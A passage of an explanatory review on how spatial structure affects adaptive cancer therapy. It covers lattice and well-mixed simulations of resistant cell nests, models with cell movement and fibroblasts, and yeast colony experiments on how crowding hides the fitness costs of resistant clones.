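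All of this depends on the rule that a cell needs a free site to divide. In the multi-drug simulations, dividing cells could sometimes replace a neighbor, and the probability of this was one of the most important parameters. If resistant cells can displace sensitive ones, or squeeze between them, a complete ring may not stop the nest from growing.

### One nest or two

If resistant cells block one another, their arrangement should matter even when their number stays the same. Strobl and colleagues placed eight resistant cells in the center of the grid as a 2×4 block, or split them into two 2×2 squares at various distances from each other. They scattered sensitive cells at random until half the grid was full, left out fitness costs and turnover, and ran each arrangement 1,000 times.

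Splitting the nest made the resistant cells harder to control, even though it gave sensitive cells more places from which to block them. The single block has 12 sites around it, and the two squares have 16 between them. The farther apart the two nests were, the sooner the tumor progressed under both treatments, and the less time adaptive therapy gained. Contact with sensitive cells is therefore not the only thing that affects control.

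Sensitive cells can block a nest at its edge, but the nest can expand there once the drug has killed them. Two round nests have about 1.4 times the total perimeter of a single round nest with the same total number of cells, so more resistant cells can divide when their surroundings are clear. Nests that start close together soon grow into each other and lose this advantage. The next round of treatment may remove a resistant cell's sensitive neighbor, but the drug will never remove a resistant one.

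The shrinking gain is weaker evidence than the earlier progression. If splitting the nest shortened the time to progression by the same percentage under both treatments, the difference in months between them would also shrink, even if sensitive cells were blocking as effectively as before. The faster growth of separated nests under continuous therapy is not ambiguous in this way and supports the idea that resistant cells restrain each other.

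Separate nests can also weaken each other's containment through the treatment rule. In one run, the nests began 16 sites apart. By day 250, sensitive cells were confining the left nest but not the right one, which had expanded by day 500. The tumor then needed more and more treatment, and by day 1,000 the drug had also cleared the sensitive cells around the left nest, releasing it.

The two nests never touched the same sensitive cells, but the drug schedule connected them because it depends on the total number of cells. This tumor started with 5,000 cells, so the drug stops when 2,500 remain. While both nests are tiny, almost all of those 2,500 are sensitive. If the right nest has grown to 1,000 cells, the drug has to reduce the sensitive population to fewer than 1,500 before it stops, and it kills sensitive cells around both nests. Once the right nest alone reaches 2,500 cells, the drug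 stays on permanently.

Turnover makes the result of splitting less predictable, because a small nest may die out by chance. On average, separated nests still led to earlier progression, but in some runs one or both died out and the tumor took far longer to progress. A rough calculation shows why small nests are more likely to die out. Suppose half of all attempts to divide fail, so that there are 30 deaths for every 50 divisions. If cells multiply and die independently, the descendants of any one cell eventually die out with probability 30/50, or 0.6. The chance that a whole group dies out is then 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, for a nest of four cells, and less than 2 percent for a single block of eight. With two nests of four, the chance of losing at least one is 24 percent.

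Strobl and colleagues conclude that adaptive therapy should work best where resistance has arisen in one place, and less well where it is present at several sites in a tumor or in several metastases. They suggest that blood tests for tumor DNA could help identify patients whose resistance arose in one place by showing how many resistant clones there are. The number of clones would be only a rough guide, since a single clone may have spread to several places.

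### Tumors that did better under continuous therapy

In some pairs of runs, continuous therapy controlled the tumor for longer than adaptive therapy did. In most of these pairs the tumor progressed under both treatments, so the main reason was not the familiar objection that adaptive therapy gives up the chance of a cure. Such results were more common with fitness costs and turnover, even though both raise the average benefit of adaptive therapy, and less common when the tumor contained more cells.

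The largest difference, more than 1,800 days, occurred in a tumor that filled a quarter of the grid and had a fitness cost and turnover rate both set at 30 percent. Only 0.1 percent of its cells, or two or three cells, were resistant at the start. Under continuous therapy, all but one of the resistant nests died out by chance. The paired runs began with the same tumor and the same random numbers, but once the treatments differed, different cells could die by chance. With so few resistant cells, losing one nest could affect the result more than the drug schedule did.

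The shape of the nests seems to have caused the worst failures in runs without turnover. Extinction cannot explain any of the failures in these runs, because resistant cells never die in them. During the pauses, sensitive cells blocked parts of a nest's border, and the nest grew branches through the remaining openings. If the 100 cells of the square block formed a line one cell wide, all of them would have room to divide in empty surroundings, instead of only 36. Once the drug had cleared the sensitive cells, the branched nests therefore expanded faster than the compact nests under continuous therapy. Across the runs, adaptive therapy tended to do worse when the nests were more ragged at day 250.

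Outcomes varied less on a larger grid, so the frequency of these failures is a poor guide to how often they would occur in real tumors, which have far more cells. But the effect of chance depends on the number of resistant cells, which may be small even in a large tumor.

*Adaptive therapy for cancer*, Strobl's doctoral thesis, tested treatment schedules in the laboratory on ovarian cancer spheroids, using PARP inhibitors, drugs that interfere with DNA repair. Continuous high-dose treatment had the best overall outcome, though the group's adaptive method compared well with other adaptive schedules. The lattice model assumes that some cells can survive any dose from the start, which puts high-dose treatment at a disadvantage it may not have had in the spheroids.

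### The same tumor without positions

Strobl and colleagues compared the lattice with a well-mixed model that uses the same rates of division, death and drug kill. In the well-mixed model, an attempt to divide succeeds with a probability equal to the unfilled fraction of the carrying capacity, so at half capacity any cell's attempt has a 50% chance of failing. On a half-full lattice with cells placed at random, only 1 attempt in 16 fails, but every attempt fails inside a solid nest.

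The lattice therefore helps resistant cells when they are scattered and hinders them when they are clustered in a few colonies. Simulations of resistant cells alone, without any drug, show both effects. A population that started from two cells grew much more slowly than in the well-mixed model, because it formed two colonies in which most cells trapped each other. Populations that started from more cells formed more colonies with more total edge, and with enough starting cells they grew faster than in the well-mixed model.

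Treated tumors followed the same pattern. The lattice model usually predicted longer control than the well-mixed model under both continuous and adaptive therapy, especially in dense tumors with rare resistance, but progression came sooner when the tumor started with many resistant cells. The well-mixed model usually predicted a larger relative benefit, which is the time gained by adaptive therapy divided by the time to progression under continuous therapy.

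These two results are compatible because resistant cells on the lattice block each other even after the drug has removed every sensitive cell. Continuous therapy therefore controls the tumor for longer, and the same gain in months is a smaller percentage. If continuous therapy controls a tumor for 10 months and adaptive therapy for 15, the relative benefit is 50 percent. If they control it for 30 and 40 months, the gain doubles but the relative benefit is only 33 percent. The sensitive cells that adaptive therapy preserves are also less useful on the lattice, because they must be at the edge of a nest to slow resistant cells, whereas each one slows every resistant cell in the well-mixed model.

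The difference in relative benefit was greatest with turnover. Strobl, West and colleagues had studied the well-mixed model first, in *Turnover modulates the need for a cost of resistance in adaptive therapy*, and suspected that it overstated the value of high turnover, since deaths in the surrounding layer might let trapped resistant cells escape. The lattice reduced that value. Besides the gaps left by deaths, another reason is that a cell on the lattice can divide into any of four neighboring sites. When 90 percent of sites are full, an attempt to divide succeeds 10 percent of the time in the well-mixed model, but a randomly placed cell on the lattice has a free neighboring site 34 percent of the time. Crowded cells on the lattice can thus replace more of their losses. In the well-mixed model, a turnover of 30 percent prevents the population from growing past 70 percent of the carrying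 capacity. A tumor that starts at 65 percent would have to reach 78 percent to count as progressed, so it never does under either treatment.

The well-mixed model also cannot produce the tumors that did better under continuous therapy, because it has no random deaths and no nests that could grow branches.

When Strobl and colleagues fitted the lattice model and the well-mixed model to the records of 65 men with prostate cancer, the well-mixed model did slightly better, mainly because the tumors seemed to regrow faster than cells on a flat grid can. Real tumors are three-dimensional, so each cell has more places to put a daughter cell, and Strobl and colleagues expect this to make resistant cells harder to contain. Normal tissue, which their lattice model also leaves out, would occupy some of those places and might help to contain resistant cells.

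## Models with moving cells, changing traits and fibroblasts

In the lattice model of Strobl and colleagues, cells never move or change type, and all their neighbors are tumor cells. Other models drop these restrictions. Most of the changes make resistant cells harder to contain, but letting a dividing cell replace its neighbor improves control.

### Resistant cells in a clump or scattered

Masud, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the spatial heterogeneity of resistant cells and fibroblasts on treatment response*, began with nearly the same lattice, division rate and treatment rule. They set both the fitness cost and turnover at 30 percent. Cells filled half of the 100 by 100 grid, and 500 of the 5,000 cells were resistant. The sensitive cells were placed at random. The resistant cells were either scattered at random, spaced as evenly as possible, or loosely clumped in a central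 square of 40 by 40 sites, where they took up less than a third of the sites.

The average times to progression over 30 runs were:

| Placement of resistant cells | Continuous therapy | Adaptive therapy | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumped | 1,662 days | 1,776 days | 114 days |
| Random | 372 days | 392 days | 20 days |
| Even | 345 days | 362 days | 17 days |

Under continuous therapy, clumping delayed progression by almost 1,300 days compared with random placement. Sensitive cells can't explain most of this delay, because the drug soon killed them. The tumor counts as progressed when it reaches 6,000 cells. Scattered resistant cells with gaps all around them can grow from 500 to 6,000 in fewer than four doublings. A central clump has to advance its edge across more than half the grid, while the cells behind the edge block each other from dividing.

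Adaptive therapy gained the most time with clumped cells, even though scattered resistant cells had more sensitive neighbors. The scattered cells multiplied so quickly that they numbered 2,500, half the tumor's starting size, by the end of the second round of treatment. After that, the drug could not shrink the tumor enough to allow another pause. The clumped tumors went through four cycles. However, the relative gain was about 7 percent with clumping and 5 percent without. Clumping therefore strengthens confinement, but mainly because resistant cells block each other.

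Masud and colleagues also let each site hold two cells, and the median time gained with clumped cells fell from 139 days to 7. Allowing two cells per site gives each daughter cell more places to go, but it also leaves the grid only a quarter full, so the drop reflects both effects.

A rough count shows why Strobl and colleagues expected a third dimension to weaken confinement. A cube of 1,000 resistant cells has 488 on its surface, while a flat square of about as many has 124 on its edge. Sensitive cells would have to fill 600 neighboring sites to enclose the cube, compared with about 130 for the square.

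### Cells that move

Masud and colleagues then let cells move into free neighboring sites, again starting with a clump of resistant cells. Without movement, tumors in this set of runs progressed at 1,667 days under continuous therapy and 1,803 under adaptive therapy. When cells tried to move twice as often as sensitive cells tried to divide, the times fell to 884 and 933 days. At four times the division rate, they were 712 and 757 days. Even slow movement can therefore greatly shorten the time to progression, since at the lower rate a cell tried to move only once every 18 or 19 days.

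When a resistant cell moves away from the edge of a nest, the cell behind it can divide into the empty site. The cell that moved may also have more free sites around it. Movement also delayed the treatment pauses, giving resistant cells more time to grow while the drug was on. At the highest movement rate, tumors completed two cycles instead of four.

The time gained by adaptive therapy fell from 136 days to 45, but the percentage gain changed little, from 8 percent to 6. Movement thus weakened confinement under both treatments, largely by making resistant cells block each other less. Cells in this model could enter only empty sites, so a resistant cell inside an unbroken ring of cells still could not get out. If real cells can squeeze between their neighbors, movement would do more harm than it did in these runs.

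### Traits that vary along a scale

In *Spatial heterogeneity and evolutionary dynamics modulate time to recurrence in continuous and adaptive cancer therapies*, Gallaher, Enriquez-Navas and colleagues (2018) modeled cells that move in continuous space instead of on a grid. The cells' sensitivity to the drug varies along a scale instead of falling into two types, and more resistant cells divide more slowly. Daughter cells inherit their mother's sensitivity, but it can drift over generations.

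Gallaher and colleagues compared continuous treatment with two adaptive schedules that adjust the dose. One changed the dose by 25 percent when the tumor's size changed by 5 percent, and the other changed it by 50 percent when the size changed by 10 percent. The second worked better, according to *In Silico Investigations of Multi-Drug Adaptive Therapy Protocols*. Masud and colleagues report a time to progression of about 400 days under continuous therapy and 700 under adaptive therapy. The benefit depended mainly on how many resistant cells were present at the start, how much the cells mixed by moving, and how quickly new resistance arose.

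In this model, unlike the two lattice models, adaptive therapy delayed progression considerably even when many cells were resistant at the start. Masud and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the dose. Cells in the lattice models received the full dose whenever the drug was on, while Gallaher and colleagues gave a fraction of it, which spares more sensitive cells during treatment. When resistant cells are rare and widely spread, however, they may face little competition by the time the tumor has shrunk to half its size. The tumor can then regrow quickly during the pause and progress sooner than under continuous therapy.

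Inherited drift weakens confinement because the surrounding cells can become resistant too. A ring of sensitive cells confines the nest inside it, but a cell in the ring may have a slightly more resistant daughter, which the drug favors over the rest of the ring. Such changes can also happen at the tumor's open edge, far from any existing nest. The introduction to *A microbial therapy-mimicry assay shows how spatial resource dynamics control resistance escape* notes that where a mutant arises can matter as much as its traits. Drift can thus turn clumped resistance into scattered resistance, and in Masud and colleagues' simulations, tumors with scattered resistance progressed far sooner.

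Drift can also reverse during a pause in treatment. Without the drug, the most sensitive cells divide fastest, so the population shifts back toward them. This helps only if more resistant cells really grow more slowly.

### New resistance every day

Resistant cells arose even faster in the multi-drug simulations. These included two drugs and four types of cell: sensitive to both drugs, resistant to one or the other, or resistant to both. At each division, a cell had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into each of the other types. Even without the drugs, a tumor of 5,000 cells loses 1,200 a day at the model's background death rate. To stay the same size, it has to replace them, and those divisions produce about one new doubly resistant cell a day.

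Some adaptive schedules still controlled these tumors. The three that adjusted the dose had *hazard ratios* between 0.13 and 0.26 against continuous treatment. A hazard ratio is the chance that a tumor progresses in the next interval under one treatment divided by the same chance under another, so these schedules cut that chance by 74 to 87 percent. The on-off schedule from the prostate cancer trial did worse than continuous treatment, with a hazard ratio of 1.67.

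In the runs where the schedules succeeded, cells sensitive to both drugs had five times the net growth rate of doubly resistant cells. When the ratio was three, two of the dose-adjusting schedules were no better than continuous treatment and the third was slightly worse. Control was therefore possible even though new resistance arose constantly, but sensitive cells had to grow much faster than the resistant ones as well as enclose them.

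### Replacing a neighbor

In the multi-drug model, a dividing cell with no free site beside it could replace a neighbor, with a probability that the researchers set at 0, 50 or 100 percent. Crowding therefore blocks division completely at 0 percent and never blocks it at 100 percent. The researchers used this rule to represent several possibilities, including cells dying from crowding and cancer cells consuming their neighbors, because nobody knows how often these happen in tumors.

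Replacement improved control in the simulations, even though it lets resistant cells break out of a ring of sensitive cells. For the schedule that adjusted both drugs together, raising the probability of replacement from 0 to 50 percent gave a hazard ratio of 0.08, and raising it from 50 to 100 percent gave a ratio of 0.05.

The likely reason is that fully sensitive cells tried to divide at a rate of 0.06 per hour and doubly resistant cells at only 0.02. With no drug present, sensitive cells at a crowded border would replace resistant cells three times as often as resistant cells replace them, so the border moves into the resistant nest. If cells can't replace their neighbors, crowding stops the nest from growing but also protects it from the faster-dividing sensitive cells.

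Replacement thus removes physical blocking but strengthens control, as long as sensitive cells divide faster and the dose is low enough for them to survive. At a concentration of one unit, a fifth of the maximum single-drug dose, either drug lowers the net growth of fully sensitive cells with room to divide from 0.05 to 0.01 per hour. Doubly resistant cells with room to divide grow at the same rate, so the sensitive cells lose their advantage. If the two types divided equally fast, replacement would favor neither, and a resistant nest could escape its ring by chance.

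### Blood vessels and uneven drug supply

In the lattice and multi-drug models, every site receives the same amount of drug. In a real tumor, the drug arrives through blood vessels, and some cells receive much less than others. *Spatial Heterogeneity in Drug Concentrations Can Facilitate the Emergence of Resistance to Cancer Therapy* (Fu, Nowak and Bonhoeffer, 2015) models tumors divided into compartments with different drug concentrations. The highest concentration is strong enough to suppress every type of cell present at the start. Where the concentration is lower, cells can keep dividing and produce resistant mutants, which may spread to compartments with more drug.

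Their model is a *branching process*, in which each cell multiplies or dies independently of the others. It captures the danger of a poorly supplied area but leaves out a possible benefit, which is that sensitive cells surviving there could compete with resistant ones. In a tumor, the effect on confinement depends on where the sensitive cells survive. Uneven supply strengthens confinement if they survive around a resistant nest. But if the nest lies near a vessel and the survivors are far away, the drug kills the sensitive cells around the nest and frees it to grow, while the distant survivors add to the tumor's measured size. A doctor who waits for the tumor to shrink by half would then have to keep treating for longer.

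*The role of environmentally mediated drug resistance in facilitating the spatial distribution of residual disease* describes a simulation with blood vessels and stroma, the supporting tissue around tumor cells. Three kinds of area emerged during treatment. In the first, the drug killed all the cancer cells. In the second, small clusters survived because nearby stromal cells protected them. In the third, cancer cells survived throughout treatment without dividing or needing that protection. Stromal cells could also move into the space left by dead cancer cells. They might therefore block resistant cells after the sensitive ones have gone, while sheltering other cancer cells from the drug.

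Blood vessels also bring oxygen, which makes it harder for sensitive cells to confine resistant cells by depleting it. In the vessel growth model in *A hybrid PDE-ABM model for angiogenesis and tumour microenvironment with application to resistance in cancer treatment* (2025), tumors grew exponentially when the oxygen supply was high. If sensitive cells hold back a resistant nest only by using up oxygen, a new vessel beside the nest could let it grow even if no sensitive cells die.

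### Fibroblasts at the edge of a nest

Fibroblasts are connective-tissue cells that produce growth factors and the fibrous material between cells. Masud and colleagues added regions of fibroblasts covering about 10 percent of the grid. Both sensitive and resistant cells divided twice as fast in these regions, or four times as fast in a second set of runs. The fibroblasts took up no grid sites, so they sped up division without blocking it.

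The position of the fibroblasts mattered more than whether they were present. When they lay over the clump of resistant cells and doubled the division rate, time to progression did not change significantly, because most of the cells there were too crowded to divide. When they formed a ring around the clump, progression came much sooner. Between days 200 and 550, the tumor grew by an average of 4.6 cells a day with the ring and 2.2 with the fibroblasts over the clump. A possible reason is that, under the growth law for a packed nest, the edge advances at a speed of *rw*, so doubling the division rate there should double the speed.

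Fibroblasts near the edge therefore weakened confinement under both treatments, and their arrangement did not significantly affect the time gained by adaptive therapy. Faster division also made sensitive cells more vulnerable, because the drug killed only cells that were trying to divide.

Masud and colleagues then simulated a patient with four metastases. One was too small to detect and had a tenth as many cells as each of the others. All four received the same treatment, which depended on the total number of cells. When the cells of the small metastasis started close together, adaptive therapy delayed overall progression from day 2,076 to day 2,302, but the small metastasis became detectable only one day later, on day 2,633 instead of day 2,632.

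When the hidden metastasis started with scattered cells, it became the largest of the four by day 399 under continuous therapy and day 574 under adaptive therapy. The larger metastases determined when the drug stopped, so the first rounds of treatment lasted long enough to kill most of the hidden metastasis's sensitive cells. A schedule that preserves competition in the tumor as a whole can therefore still eliminate that competition in one part.

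### Neighbors that protect or help resistant cells

Fibroblasts can also protect cancer cells from drugs, an effect that Masud and colleagues did not model. Much of the evidence comes from lung cancer. *Dissecting the Spatially Restricted Effects of Microenvironment-Mediated Resistance on Targeted Therapy Responses* describes how targeted drugs can be much less effective against tumor cells grown with fibroblasts. In experimental lung tumors driven by changes in the *ALK* gene, *Multifactorial stroma-mediated resistance is a major contributor to residual disease under targeted therapies in lung cancers* found that tumor cells next to stroma were protected from treatment by several signals acting together.

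Other lung cancer studies identify some of the ways fibroblasts may make cancer cells resistant. The review *Drug-Tolerant Persister Cells and Tumor Dormancy in NSCLC* describes fibroblasts that produce the growth factor HGF, which makes cancer cells resistant to drugs that target EGFR, a protein that drives some lung cancers. *Cancer-associated fibroblasts promote drug resistance in ALK-driven lung adenocarcinoma cells by upregulating lipid biosynthesis* links resistance to increased fat production in the cancer cells.

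This protection makes the distinction between sensitive and resistant cells less clear, because the same cell may survive beside a fibroblast and die a short distance away. It could strengthen confinement if protected sensitive cells surround a fully resistant nest. But protected cells that keep dividing under the drug cause the same problem as resistant ones, and they gain room when the drug kills their neighbors.

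Sensitive cells could also reverse the usual effect by helping resistant cells to grow. Many well-mixed models exclude this from the start. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy*, resistant cells divide at their full rate multiplied by

1 − (*βS* + *R*)/*K*,

where *S* and *R* are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, *K* is the carrying capacity and *β* measures how strongly sensitive cells suppress resistant ones. With 5,000 sensitive cells, 1,000 resistant cells and a carrying capacity of 10,000, this factor is 0.4 when *β* is 1 and 0.9 when *β* is 0. If sensitive cells helped resistant ones, *β* would be negative. At −0.2, the factor would be 1.0, and removing the sensitive cells would slow the resistant ones. Sun and colleagues consider only positive values.

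In the lung cancer experiments, the help came from stroma rather than from sensitive cells. In breast cancer, resistant cells produce estradiol, which helps sensitive cells. Masud and colleagues describe another interaction in breast cancer that could help resistant cells indirectly. Tumor cells release TGF-β, a signaling protein that changes nearby fibroblasts and makes them produce more of the growth factor EGF, which speeds up the tumor's growth. If sensitive cells supply much of the TGF-β and resistant cells respond to the EGF, keeping sensitive cells alive to contain resistant cells could instead make the resistant cells grow faster.

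## Mechanical crowding and resistant mutants in yeast colonies

In the lattice models, a cell with no free site beside it cannot divide, but growing cells in a packed yeast colony make room by pushing the cells ahead of them toward the edge. The clearest effect of this pushing is on resistant cells already at the edge, which can stay there much longer than their own growth rate would allow because faster-growing sensitive cells push them outward. Crowding therefore seems to hide the fitness disadvantage of resistance, whereas Bacevic and colleagues concluded from their spheroids that spatial structure amplifies it.

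### Colonies as a record of competition

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, cannot move by itself, so any movement inside a colony comes from growth. *Genetic drift opposes mutualism during spatial population expansion* (2014) credits Hallatschek and colleagues with the standard experiment. Researchers give two strains different fluorescent colors, mix them and place a drop on agar. As the colony spreads, the strains separate into colored wedges called *sectors*. Only cells near the edge, or *front*, keep growing, so the borders between sectors stay in place behind them. A single photograph therefore shows how wide each clone was at every earlier stage. *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (2012) found that after about 90 hours the radius of such colonies increases at a constant speed, as the growth law for a packed nest predicts.

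Kayser, Schreck and colleagues (2019), in *Collective motion conceals fitness differences in crowded cellular populations*, grew two strains side by side along a straight front. Strain yJK22 resists the drug hygromycin B, and strain yMM9 is sensitive to it. The plates at first contained no hygromycin. The growth difference came from a low dose of a second drug, cycloheximide, rather than from resistance itself. Cycloheximide slowed only the resistant strain, whose doubling rate was 6 percent lower.

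A simple model of how fast the resistant clone should disappear assumes that the speed of each part of the front depends only on the growth rate of the cells there. While the sensitive front advances 100 µm, the resistant front advances 94 µm. Sensitive cells at the border also spread sideways, and in the same time they can reach any point within 100 µm of where they started. At a height of 94 µm, they have moved √(100² − 94²), or 34 µm, into the resistant clone. Counting both sides, the clone therefore loses 68 µm of its width for every 100 µm that the sensitive front advances. A clone 230 µm wide should be gone from the front after the sensitive front has advanced about 340 µm.

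Wide clones did narrow at a constant rate, as this model predicts. But once a clone was less than about 230 µm (46 cells) wide, it narrowed more and more slowly and formed a long, thin streak. In one round colony, every slower-growing sector still extended to the front after eight days.

Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2018), in *Physical interactions reduce the power of natural selection in growing yeast colonies*, found the same effect without using a drug to slow one strain. They used strains whose doubling times responded differently to temperature, so they could control the growth difference by changing the temperature. Physical interactions kept slower strains at the front longer and slowed the spread of faster strains. When the temperature changed over time, this delay helped keep both strains in the colony.

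### How faster cells push slower ones outward

Only cells in a layer behind the front grow, and they push everything ahead of them outward. Where a slow clone lags, the front bends inward and forms a dent. The growing layer fans out behind the dent, so each micrometer of front has more growing cells behind it than on a straight front. If the layer has depth *λ* and the dent has a radius of curvature *R*, the growing area behind each unit of front is

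*λ*(1 + *λ*/2*R*),

compared with *λ* on a straight front. The extra growth has to go somewhere, so the dent advances faster by the factor in brackets.

Kayser and colleagues describe the speed of the front by

*v* = *v*₀(1 + *T*/*R*),

where *v*₀ is the speed of a straight front of the same strain. The length *T* acts like a surface tension, because it smooths out dents. The area calculation gives *T* = *λ*/2. Their two fits to the yeast data agree well with this, although they made them with different models. A simulation of individual pushing cells matched best with *λ* at 45 µm, and the equation matched best with *T* at 25 µm.

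A slight dent is enough to protect a narrow clone. A strain that grows 6 percent more slowly keeps pace when 0.94(1 + 25/*R*) equals 1, which gives an *R* of about 390 µm. Across a clone 50 µm wide, the dent is only 0.8 µm deep, about a sixth of a yeast cell's diameter. Clone borders move at right angles to the front, so on a dent this shallow they run almost straight outward. By this rough calculation, the clone loses about 13 µm of width for every 100 µm of advance, instead of 68. Its borders become even straighter as it narrows.

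Chance can still remove a narrow clone. Kayser and colleagues also mixed single resistant cells into sensitive colonies, at 5 percent of the total, and followed roughly 3,500 sectors in 12 colonies. All sectors with the 6 percent disadvantage eventually disappeared from the front, but the probability of remaining there fell several orders of magnitude more slowly than the simple model predicted.

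To see what this delay would mean for treatment, they let one such colony grow for four days and then applied enough hygromycin to stop the sensitive cells completely. Eight resistant clones were still at the front, and all eight were spreading outward by day 6. The resistant clones inside the colony stayed confined.

### A stable width in round colonies

Aif, Appold and colleagues studied what happens when such clones survive long enough to lose their fitness cost. In *Evolutionary rescue of resistant mutants is governed by a balance between radial expansion and selection* (2022), they mixed one part of a hygromycin-resistant strain, yJK26, with nine parts of a sensitive strain, yMG10. Cycloheximide again imposed the fitness cost, this time about 1.3 percent. They calculated this cost from how fast clones narrowed rather than from doubling rates, so it isn't directly comparable with the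 6 percent in the earlier experiment.

The researchers also built a genetic switch into the resistant cells. A cell could randomly and permanently turn from red to blue-green, after which it grew as fast as the sensitive cells but remained resistant. The switch represents a *compensatory mutation*, a second mutation that removes the cost of the first. The researchers photographed about 10,000 resistant clones once a day.

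Clones that kept their fitness cost widened at first, but once the colony's radius reached about 4 mm, their average width stayed near 50 µm, or about ten cells. Aif and colleagues explain this as a balance between the colony's lengthening perimeter, which stretches every clone, and competition with faster neighbors, which narrows the slower ones. At a radius of 4 mm, stretching widens a 50 µm clone by 1.25 µm for every 100 µm the radius grows. Over the same growth, competition at full strength should narrow a clone with a 1.3 percent cost by at least 16 µm. If the two effects balance, competition must have been at less than a tenth of its full strength.

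This balance is stable only if competition weakens faster than stretching as a clone gets narrower. Otherwise, a clone slightly below the balance width would keep shrinking. Aif and colleagues chose a formula with this property, in which a cost *s* acts as if it were

2*s*/(1 + e^(*w*c/*w*)),

where *w* is the clone's width and *w*c is an adjustable critical width. A clone at the critical width feels 54 percent of its cost, and one a fifth as wide feels about 1 percent. The formula reproduced the clones' survival, and no constant cost did, however small. Such a fit would be weak evidence by itself, because the researchers picked the formula for its shape. But a simulated tumor of cells that pushed each other also kept slower clones at a steady width, about three cells, without the formula. The cost there was 21 percent.

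Long survival gave clones time to acquire a compensatory change that removed their growth disadvantage. The proportion that did so and lasted to the end of the experiment was ten times higher than in a model where competition acted at full strength. This made treatment more likely to fail only later in the experiment. When hygromycin stopped the sensitive cells on day 5, about as many resistant clones regrew with the switch active as without it, but when treatment began on day 9, significantly more regrew with the switch active. A compensated clone starts as a single cell inside a narrow clone, so chance can easily remove it before it widens. By the end of the experiment, about 2.5 times as many clones survived at the front with the switch as without it.

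### Hidden at the front, irrelevant inside

In the yeast experiments, the researchers mainly checked whether a resistant clone was still at the front, while Bacevic and colleagues measured the resistant share of the whole spheroid. A clone can last a long time at the front while its share falls. For example, a clone that stays 50 µm wide occupies 0.2 percent of the colony's perimeter when the radius is 4 mm, and 0.1 percent at 8 mm. It has survived longer than its growth rate predicts, but the sensitive cells are still outgrowing it.

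Most resistant clones also fall behind the front. *Excess of mutational jackpot events in expanding populations revealed by spatial Luria–Delbrück experiments* (2016) describes costly resistant clones that keep up only briefly before faster sensitive cells overtake and enclose them. An enclosed clone can't escape unless the cells around it disappear, even if it grows faster. This agrees with the simulated spheroids, where removing the fitness cost mattered much less than the resistant cells' starting position.

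A cell's own growth rate is thus a poor predictor of how well it does, both at the front and in the interior. Slow-growing cells at the front do better than their growth rate would predict because other cells push them along. In the interior, even fast-growing cells do badly because they have no opportunity to divide. If most resistant cells are in the interior, resistance can appear to slow growth more than it does, as in the lattice model. "Amplifies the fitness penalty" is therefore a misleading description of the spheroid result, at least if the simulation identifies the cause correctly.

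The fitness cost matters most before treatment, when it helps determine which clones fall behind and become enclosed. Once the drug stops the sensitive cells from growing, a resistant clone at the front has little competition, and a fitness cost of a few percent hardly slows it.

Spheroids grown without any drug had no detectable R50 cells after 28 days, which is harder to reconcile with the yeast experiments. A clone that starts from one R50 cell is very narrow, so if tumor cells push like yeast, its neighbors should have protected it well at the surface. R50's poor tolerance of low oxygen may have outweighed this protection. With only about 15 R50 cells per spheroid, chance and burial may also have removed most of them early. Bacevic and colleagues did not track individual clones at the surface, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

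### How far yeast resembles a tumor

Yeast is a reasonable model for densely packed cells that stay in place and grow mainly at the edge. The pushing effect doesn't seem to depend on features specific to yeast. Kayser and colleagues also saw it in *E. coli*, a rod-shaped bacterium, and in simulations with cells of different shapes. Giometto and colleagues suggest that it could explain why the clones in some tumors appear to compete on equal terms.

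Colyer and colleagues note, however, that several common cancers have glandular structures and spread when single cells or small clusters invade neighboring tissue. These tumors have no continuous front where fast cells could push slow ones along. Cell death would also weaken the effect, because it opens gaps where clones can mix and makes it easier for faster-growing cells to take over. Aif and colleagues acknowledge that their yeast model leaves out cell migration and adhesion between cells.

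Even in a tumor that grows at its edge, the strength of the effect would depend on the depth of the growing layer. Giometto and colleagues confirmed in yeast that the strength of selection depends on this depth. Kayser and colleagues expect a thinner layer, such as one with a poor nutrient supply, to hide growth differences less. The cells' mechanical properties may matter too. In *Mechanical interactions in bacterial colonies and the surfing probability of beneficial mutations*, the shape, elasticity and friction of simulated cells affected a faster-growing mutant's chance of forming a large sector by changing the roughness of the front and the direction in which cells pointed.

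For treatment, the largest difference between yeast colonies and tumors is that dead yeast cells keep their structure and continue to take up space, whereas a dead tumor cell can leave a gap. Hygromycin in these colonies therefore resembles the low dose in the spheroids, which stopped sensitive cells from dividing but left them in place. This experiment cannot be used to measure how many enclosed clones a higher dose would release by clearing the cells around them. But resistant clones can escape even when the sensitive cells remain. In *A microbial therapy-mimicry assay shows how spatial resource dynamics control resistance escape*, some escaped from inside yeast colonies while treatment only paused the growth of the cells around them.

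## Yeast colonies under pulsed treatment

In *A microbial therapy-mimicry assay shows how spatial resource dynamics control resistance escape* (September 2026), Nico Appold, Timon Citak, Auguste Palm and Jona Kayser argue that sensitive cells growing at the edge of a yeast colony confine resistant clones inside it by using up resources. A treatment that only pauses the sensitive cells' growth lets nutrients reach the interior, which would explain why clones escaped although the cells around them were still in place. If the researchers are right, sensitive cells must keep growing to confine resistant ones, and a doctor who pauses treatment gives the sensitive cells time to start growing again.

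### Yeast that becomes resistant as it grows

Appold and colleagues used heat as the treatment, altering baker's yeast so that it grows at 30 °C but stops at 35 °C. As a colony grows, some of its cells switch permanently to a resistant form, which keeps growing at 35 °C and glows in a different color. An enzyme occasionally starts this switch by cutting out a piece of a cell's DNA. This turns on a green fluorescent protein and a second enzyme, which removes the inserted DNA that made the cell sensitive to heat. In the spheroid experiments, researchers mixed in all the resistant cells at the start, but here new ones appear for as long as sensitive cells divide.

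Resistance doesn't slow growth at 30 °C. The resistant and sensitive cells grew equally fast in liquid culture, and neither increased its share in colonies that started with one resistant cell for every thousand sensitive ones. So if a resistant clone stops growing inside an untreated colony, its position is the cause. The heat also reaches every part of the colony, so a cell's dose doesn't depend on its depth, whereas the drug dose in the spheroids may have.

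Each colony grew from a single cell, and each plate held up to 20 colonies. The colonies spent a day at 30 °C, and then a microscope photographed them every half hour for up to a week.

### One clone under three treatments

Suppose a cell becomes resistant just behind the colony's edge. Without treatment, the advancing edge leaves the new clone behind. The clone's cells soon stop dividing, although they could grow as fast as any others in the colony.

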